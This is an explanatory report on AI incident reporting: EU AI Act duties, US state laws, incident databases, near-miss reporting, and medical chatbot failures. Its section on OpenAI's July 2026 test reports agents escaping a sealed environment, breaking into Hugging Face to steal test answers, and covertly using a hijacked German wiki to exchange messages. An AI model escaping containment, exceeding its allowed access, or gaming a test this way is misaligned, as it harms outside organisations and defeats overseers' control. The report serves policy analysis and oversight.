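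The order of events doesn't prove that public attention caused the disclosures. OpenAI had begun its rollback before it published anything, and users would have noticed the change anyway. Anthropic couldn't have explained its faults before finding them, although it could have told users earlier that it was investigating. Public pressure probably influenced how much detail the companies gave more than whether they disclosed anything.

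The false tip is the one clear exception. No outsider knew that an AI had written it, and the police found it in their records only because Anthropic told them to look. Even so, earlier incidents, including one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had already made the conduct of AI agents a political issue. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies.

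None of the three product cases involved a failure that the company found and published before anyone complained, which would be a better test. The failures were also unusually easy for the public to notice. Millions of people saw ChatGPT's flattery, programmers use Claude Code all day and know when it gets worse, and Grok posted in public. Few people would notice a wrong dose in one patient's prescription, so the provider could go for months without knowing it had anything to disclose.

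## Who must be told about a failure, and how soon?

Companies mostly choose what to tell the public about a failure, but they have less choice about telling a regulator. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but each law covers only certain systems and kinds of harm. A provider can therefore be required to report a fatal error in one place but not in another.

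### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73, the EU AI Act's main reporting rule, applies to providers of high-risk systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as sensitive, as it does for recruitment and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

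Providers must report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the outcomes below. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines, which depend on the type of harm.

| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
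| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days (2 if the infringement is widespread) |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines are outer limits, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part, and it can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The report goes to the authority that supervises AI products in the country where the incident happened. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authority.

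The provider must also investigate the failure. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, the provider must tell the authority before making the change. A provider that wants to repair a dangerous fault quickly therefore has a practical reason to report early.

None of this applies yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026. It moves the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

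The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It does not seem to have published a final version. Companies need one because the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which DLA Piper (2025) says has drawn broad criticism from industry.

The draft narrows at least one of those terms. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. One example of a reportable breach is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. A lender that refused a single applicant for that reason might break the law without having to report it.

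Once the rules apply, failing to report could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

### The most capable models

A separate EU duty is already in force. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, the providers of these models have had to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay".

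A voluntary Code of Practice defines that phrase in days. Signatories have 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A provider that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55, but has no agreed deadlines.

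The 5-day category is an important addition because the Act's own definition doesn't mention break-ins. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the Code mentions near misses in three places, all concerned with how a provider reassesses its own risks. A signatory should therefore learn from near misses but doesn't have to report them. Hennis also notes that, under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for a company to keep quiet, although a report can still lead to awkward questions.

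The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's preferred first step. If these fail, the Office can demand information, test the model or require repairs.

Lawyers disagree about how much further the Office can go. Wilson Sonsini says it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the Office can't keep a model off the European market and can do no more than impose fines. Both may be right in practice, if a provider that refuses such a request risks a fine but can keep selling the model.

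### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

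Only four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

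A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for reporting an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report other deadly faults it learns of.

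New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues say the amended law uses California's definition instead. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted California's definition in its law SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

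New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than the EU's 10 days for a death, but New York's definition excludes most of the deaths that the EU's includes. For critical infrastructure, the EU's deadline is shorter, at 2 days. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* is therefore only partly right to call New York's deadline more demanding than the rules in Europe.

Neither state has published any incident reports under these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Arnold and Llerena expect the reports to contain little information, because the laws require not much more than the date of the event and a brief description.

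The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Arnold and Llerena still treated all three laws as valid in July 2026.

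### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The first major test of these laws came from an internal experiment at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks inside a sealed environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July.

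OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. Experts disagree about whether it had to.

The argument against a duty to report is that the Article 55 duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI says a model it never released was the main driver of the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. He concludes that the incident "likely falls outside" the reporting rules, and recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report accidents during such tests.

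The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, weakens that argument. It was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out, so OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and could perhaps argue that this was no longer the product it sold. But Article 55 applies to models, and switching off a filter around a model doesn't obviously create a new one. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. It would be much harder to show that a break-in by unreleased models alone had to be reported.

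The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody has settled whether an accidental escape counts as such a test. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might amount to placing it on the market, and said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law changed if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models.

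The incident must also be serious, even if the model is on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A lawyer might struggle to call this "serious harm to property", the closest category in the Act. The incident fits far more easily into the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the Code. On balance, reporting was the safer course for OpenAI and probably the correct one.

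The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. If no outside organisation had suffered serious harm by then, those escapes were at most near misses, which neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to report. If providers had to report near misses, the AI Office could have learned of the escapes about six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

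OpenAI's duty under the US state laws is even less certain. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three categories that require actual harm of the specified kinds, which leaves deception. They then take that definition apart:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, but they may also just have used every available means to complete the task.
- The test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for deliberate tests arguably doesn't apply.
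- The incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest element to prove because this attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often needs a report to find out whether these conditions are met. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour in dangerous fields and failed safeguards, even when no harm resulted. To limit the work, most reports could be periodic, and a company could send a short notice first during an emergency. A broader duty would still give regulators many reports of minor events to read.

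### What the Commission asked next

OpenAI's other incidents don't seem to have made the EU threshold any clearer. Its agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, with no measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident. About eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that the company had not. Regnier's confirmation is more direct evidence, but he wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

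Euractiv's main story was about a third incident, in which outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting the duty to report rather narrowly.

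By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, which MLex described as its first regulatory move under the Act. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. The office's requests covered the models' security, outside evaluation and monitoring of their use.

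The Commission had asked both companies for more information by late November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's question about the number of incidents suggests that it had not received a report of every one.

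### A patient's death under each law

The laws apply quite differently when the failure is an ordinary medical error. Suppose a woman in Dublin asks a general chatbot how often to take her new methotrexate tablets. It tells her daily instead of weekly, and she follows the advice and dies. Her daughter finds the conversation and sends it to the provider on 1 March 2027. The chatbot runs on one of the provider's own models, which is powerful enough to fall under both Article 55 and the US laws. The provider has also signed the Code of Practice.

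| Law | In force on 1 March 2027? | Must the provider report the death? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Not in practice | No | None |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Yes | Probably | 11 March |
| California, SB 53 (if she had lived there) | Yes | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (if she had lived there) | Yes, if it starts on time | No | None |

Article 73 would probably not help the daughter even if she wrote in 2029. The death clearly meets the definition of a serious incident, but Article 73 also requires the chatbot to be high-risk, and the list of sensitive uses does not include answering a patient's question about a drug. The result could change if a hospital bought a chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency, which is a listed use.

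The chatbot could also be high-risk as a medical device. Whether it counts as one depends largely on what its provider intends it to do. Paul, Weiss explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, forbidding medical use in the terms isn't enough to avoid high-risk status if the marketing or the product's own examples encourage a high-risk use. But for medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The separate rules on devices cover the reporting of deaths.

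Article 55 is therefore the duty most likely to apply. Its definition of a serious incident covers the death of one person, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include a patient who acts on a wrong answer. The duty is to report serious incidents, with no minimum number of victims, so the text gives little support to a provider who argues that Article 55 exists to control systemic risks and that one wrong dose isn't systemic. The ten days start once the provider reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the death, so it can't wait for a coroner to prove the cause.

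The death fits none of California's four categories. Nobody had tampered with the model's weights, the developer had not lost control of it, and it had not deceived its developer to escape monitoring. One death is also far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Even if the same fault killed 60 Californians, the provider would probably not have to report the deaths. They would come from 60 separate conversations instead of a single incident, and wrong advice about a dose isn't a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would be the same.

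The one duty that probably applies also depends on the daughter opening the chat and complaining to the right company. If she had never opened it, the provider would have had no reason to connect its model with the death, and the ten-day period would not have begun. If the chatbot had been a small firm's health app built on the same model, she might have complained to the firm instead. Article 55 would still bind only the model's provider, which might never hear from the firm.

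Nobody outside the Commission knows whether providers file reports about deaths like this one. The EU filings that have become public are about AI agents that took over or broke into other people's computers. A family or a doctor can also report the case voluntarily to a public incident database, and hospitals and device makers have their own reporting duties.

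## What do public incident databases show, and what do they miss?

Regulators have published almost none of the reports that companies file under these laws, so anyone who wants to compare failures has to use public databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. They cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, robotaxis and licence-plate readers, and they rely mainly on news stories.

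### How the databases gather cases

Anyone can submit a news story or document to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident, which then gets a number. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the work in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI. By September 2026, incident numbers on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1697. Editors can label entries with several classification schemes, some for causes and some for harms, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

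AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes its repository as an independent initiative in the public interest. It also takes submissions from the public, and each entry records details such as the developer, deployer, system's purpose, harms and responses. Because the repository includes controversies, an entry need not involve proven harm. Popchanovska and colleagues drew 1,478 entries from it for their study, and reported that AIAAIC's classification of harms is based on more than 2,000 incidents.

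The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, because it is mostly automated. It collects stories from a news service, and an AI model summarizes each event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard.

The software's classifications need checking. Of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, it classed 11 as incidents and 6 as hazards. The hazards included a warning from Denmark's central bank and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One entry classed as an incident combined a cyberattack on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The AI-written explanation treated the test as actual harm. Another entry from that day seems to cover the same Canadian attack.

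### Why the entries can't give a failure rate

The databases can't provide a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, because they contain an unknown share of the failures and no figures on use.

Suppose a popular chatbot answers 100 million medical questions a year and 1,000 of its answers injure someone, while a specialist tool answers 1 million and 50 of its answers injure someone. An answer from the specialist tool is five times as likely to injure someone. But if 2 per cent of the injuries reach the news, a database compiled from news reports will have 20 entries for the chatbot and one for the specialist tool.

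The share of failures that reaches the news can also change while the systems stay the same. Someone has to notice the failure, connect it with AI and tell a journalist, and then an editor or a program has to pick up the story. The wrong methotrexate dose could go unrecorded if any of these steps failed.

Editors' interests also affect the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the roundup for November to January. Atherton warns against treating these counts as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because reports of AI-generated election videos there led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases.

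Some cases are added to the databases years after they happen. One entry added in September 2026 is based on an October 2022 news story about a Kansas police officer who used licence-plate readers to follow his wife. Totals for past years can therefore change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

The OECD's monitor shows incidents as a share of all AI news, which is meant to adjust for growing press interest. That share has fallen, which could mean that AI is becoming safer, or just that journalists are writing more about new models and stock prices.

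Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI incidents.

The databases are more useful for showing that a type of failure can happen. A hospital about to buy an AI scribe can find the case of an Australian patient whose record included a false claim of drug use, and can test the product for similar fabrications. But medical cases are easy to overlook. None of Atherton's ten headings is for healthcare, and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke is listed under the same heading as robotaxis and delivery robots.

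### What happens after an incident, according to the press

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to incidents using 9,705 entries from all three databases: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. For each entry, they used only the first linked news article.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, processed every article and listed what anyone had done after the incident. It listed responses for 6,902 articles and returned "No mitigation taken" for the other 2,803. That label could also mean that the article didn't describe an AI incident, so 2,803 is not a count of companies that did nothing.

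The model then worked through the responses in batches and drafted categories from them. The researchers compared these drafts by hand with an existing MIT classification based on published guidance about what organisations should do. They kept its 23 subcategories and added nine. GPT-5-mini then gave each entry up to five labels from the combined list of 32. A formatting fault removed nine entries, which left 6,893.

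Seven of the nine additions form four new types of response. The table gives the lowest and highest share of classified entries across the three databases.

| Response | Examples | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive action | Disabling a feature, pausing a system in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal and regulatory action | Lawsuits, court orders, official investigations | 33.5–44.6% |
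| Financial and market measures | Compensation, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3.3–4.4% |
| At least one of these four types | | 52.9–62.4% |
| At least one of the nine added subcategories | | 76.9–80.5% |

The last figure is higher because it includes two additions to MIT's categories: investigating the incident, and training or supporting people afterwards. Investigations alone appear in 30.1 to 42.8 per cent of entries.

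Legal action is probably less common in reality than in this table, because lawsuits are public and newsworthy, while companies usually don't disclose their engineers' repairs. Denial may be more common than it appears here, since journalists seldom write about a company's silence.

A "response" can also be an action taken against the company. In one case that Popchanovska and colleagues trace, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him a refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

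A second AI model compared 375 of the extracted statements with their articles and judged 86.7 per cent faithful. Most of the others left out the article's hedging or didn't say who had made a claim, which can make an allegation read as fact. The labels are rough. In one odd case, GPT-5-mini recorded a denial because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." Two people independently labelled 300 entries and chose identical sets of labels for only 81. The model matched one of them exactly on 145 entries and the other on 165, so it agreed with each person more often than they agreed with each other. But the people and the model had only the names of the labels, not their definitions.

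The study records which responses were reported but not whether they worked, so another airline can't learn from Air Canada's entry whether the update stopped the chatbot from giving made-up refund rules.

### What reporting forms ask

If asked, people directly involved in an incident can provide details that a journalist can't. Perset and colleagues' framework for the OECD has 29 criteria. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on reporting systems in other fields. In 2025, Dixon and Frase proposed the contents of a mandatory report. The European Commission has published templates for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act. The table follows a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues.

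| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | How people used it, how independently it acted, whether several systems interacted | The developer's technical documents about the system, model and data | Product details, such as its EU database number and software version |
| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; faults in the data, model or system | Detailed categories from the start | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to the final report |
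| Harm | Type, severity and the groups affected, such as children or businesses | Type and severity, plus how often it happened, whether it can be repaired and whether people could opt out | Type and severity, mainly for users |

The differences would matter in the methotrexate case, where the doctor uses the chatbot but the patient takes the overdose. Someone who read the Commission's questions about users literally could report that the error harmed nobody. The OECD's criteria would cover the patient and the doctor's overreliance, but a clinic might not be able to complete all 29 in the first few days.

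Dates can also be ambiguous. The Commission asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but doesn't define these events. If the clinic switches off the chatbot on 3 March and the last patient stops taking daily tablets on 20 March, either could be the end date.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the reporter file a short first report, marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and then file fuller reports under the same reference number. This would suit the clinic, which could identify the product and the wrong dose immediately but might wait weeks for its provider to explain the cause.

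### Seven choices in designing a system

A form is only one part of a reporting system. Wei and Heim studied nine industries and identified seven choices that designers of such systems must make. For each choice, the table compares Article 73 of the EU AI Act with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and other aviation workers report dangers confidentially.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | Article 73 |
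|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, workers, companies, governments and others | Aviation workers, to the space agency NASA | Mainly providers, to the supervising authority |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and rights |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Includes hazards and near misses | Harm |
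| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the authority |
| What follows | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action | Sharing safety lessons | Investigation and possible regulatory action |

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A pharmacist who has caught a wrong dose may gladly report it to help other clinics, but not if the report could get her own clinic fined. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, and suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each.

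### Should companies have to report near misses?

The EU requires reports only of serious harm, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase want mandatory reports of every incident, however minor, and of near misses.

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault sooner. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. In the earlier example, with 97 near misses and three illnesses in a month, the first near miss would probably happen on the first day. The first illness would take about ten days on average, and the fault would take longer to discover if nobody connected that illness with the chatbot.

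Minor failures can also add up. A chatbot that slightly misstates the side effects of a common drug may do little harm to any one patient but affect thousands.

The main practical objection to collecting reports of near misses is the burden on companies and regulators. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. A regulator that received 100 reports of harm a year could then expect up to 30,000 reports of near misses. Reading them at half an hour each would take 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for about nine people, and a national regulator could probably afford that.

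A generative AI chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes 10,000 errors a day, most of which aren't worth reporting. A workable rule would have to limit reporting to errors that nearly caused serious harm, and let a company describe repeated cases of the same fault in one report.

The rule would also need to be precise. When US car-safety rules did not make clear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

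Companies also worry about lawsuits. McGregor explains that an injured person's lawyers would want to obtain a detailed record of harm. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. A near miss causes no injury to sue over, but if the same fault later kills a patient, a report of the near miss could show that the company knew about the fault.

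McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This might get more faults repaired but could also make it harder for an injured patient to find out what the company knew. There is also a commercial argument for openness. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that, without good government statistics, people will blame responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one.

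Evidence from cybersecurity supports mandatory reporting, though only of actual breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. They also found that most systems for reporting near misses are voluntary, and that researchers agree people should not be punished for reporting their own. Voluntary reporting without punishment is the stronger model for near misses in AI as well, because a company can easily avoid a mandatory report by not looking for them.

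### Why aviation's system is hard to copy

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual example of voluntary reporting done well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports, some with information that no other source had.

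The same design failed on US railways. The rail regulator set up a confidential reporting system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

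Another difficulty is protecting those who file reports from legal action. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot, but a similar promise from an AI regulator wouldn't stop a patient from suing the provider. Lawmakers would also have to restrict the use of near-miss reports in court, which could deprive injured people of evidence.

Chatbot errors can also be harder to notice than near misses in aviation. A pilot knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but a patient may not know that a chatbot gave the wrong dose. Hospital staff are better able to notice such errors, and some hospitals already share safety reports through networks such as the one run by the US organisation ECRI.

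Aviation learns from accidents partly because specialist teams investigate them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that aviation's public records come from these teams' extensive work. An entry in an AI incident database, by contrast, may be based on a single news article.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because governments have long collected data on them and companies object less. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security is politically sensible, but it would leave out the methotrexate error, which didn't involve an attacker or a breach.

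## What has happened when patients followed chatbot advice?

The methotrexate overdose is hypothetical. In real cases, the evidence linking the chatbot's answer to the patient's illness is usually incomplete. In the best-documented case, doctors proved that a man had poisoned himself but never saw the advice he said he had followed.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A 60-year-old man in Seattle went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how an odd blood test result led to the diagnosis. His chloride level appeared far too high, although his sodium was normal. The usual laboratory test for chloride can register bromide, a chemically similar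 substance, as chloride.

Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape. The hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. A more specific test measured his bromide level at 1,700 mg per litre. The normal range is 0.9 to 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after his discharge he was still well without medication.

As he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to try removing chloride from his diet instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

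The poisoning is beyond doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it depends on the account of a patient who was recovering from psychosis. His doctors could not see the conversation. From the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so they asked version 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with. Its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

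This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show what he read. As the doctors describe it, their question did not mention food, and bromide can replace chloride for other purposes, such as cleaning. If the man asked a similar question, ChatGPT's error was to leave out a warning he needed. If he asked what to put on his food instead of salt, the same answer would have been a far worse error. He might also have found bromide without ChatGPT, since he had already decided to give up chloride.

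The medical record links the illness to the chatbot, so this counts as confirmed harm, but nobody will ever know exactly what ChatGPT told him. Press coverage has obscured that uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, and dates the 2025 case report to 2026. A careless researcher could mistake the article for a report of a second case with better evidence.

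OpenAI did not dispute the account when a reporter asked about it. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. The answer the doctors got from version 3.5 apparently contained no such encouragement.

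### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The man in Seattle had used a general chatbot for a purpose its terms excluded, whereas Tessa was built for health. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it to people worried about their weight and body image, and it had better evidence than most health chatbots. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those who did not.

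In that trial, Tessa's replies came from a fixed set that people had written. But in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had given her tips for losing weight, including cutting calories and weighing herself regularly. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. The psychologist Alexis Conason tried Tessa and got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, days before its staffed helpline was due to close.

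The likely cause was a change by Cass, the company that ran the chatbot. Its chief executive told the US radio network NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, and that NEDA's contract allowed this. NEDA's chief executive replied that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it.

Without the contract, outsiders can't tell who was right about permission. On either account, though, the chatbot people used in 2023 differed from the one Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested. Their trial could still show that the older, scripted version helped people, but it gave no evidence about what a generative feature would write when someone asked how to lose weight.

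NEDA acknowledged that Tessa might have given harmful information, and the screenshots are good evidence that it did. No one has publicly traced an injury to the advice. Maxwell was well enough to recognise it as dangerous, so the error was caught in use, but she said it would have been a serious threat to her when she was ill. It is not known how many other people received similar advice or whether any of them followed it.

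### Health errors in Google's AI Overviews

People had to seek out Tessa, whereas anyone who uses Google may get a medical answer from AI without asking for one. AI Overviews are summaries that a generative model writes and Google displays above its search results. On 2 January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation in which health charities and doctors criticised several of them:

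- One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of what patients need, because many struggle to keep up their weight and may become too weak for treatment.
- Another gave "normal" ranges for liver blood tests with little context and no allowance for age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that their results were fine.
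- A third listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A woman with symptoms might ignore them because her last Pap test was clear.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate.

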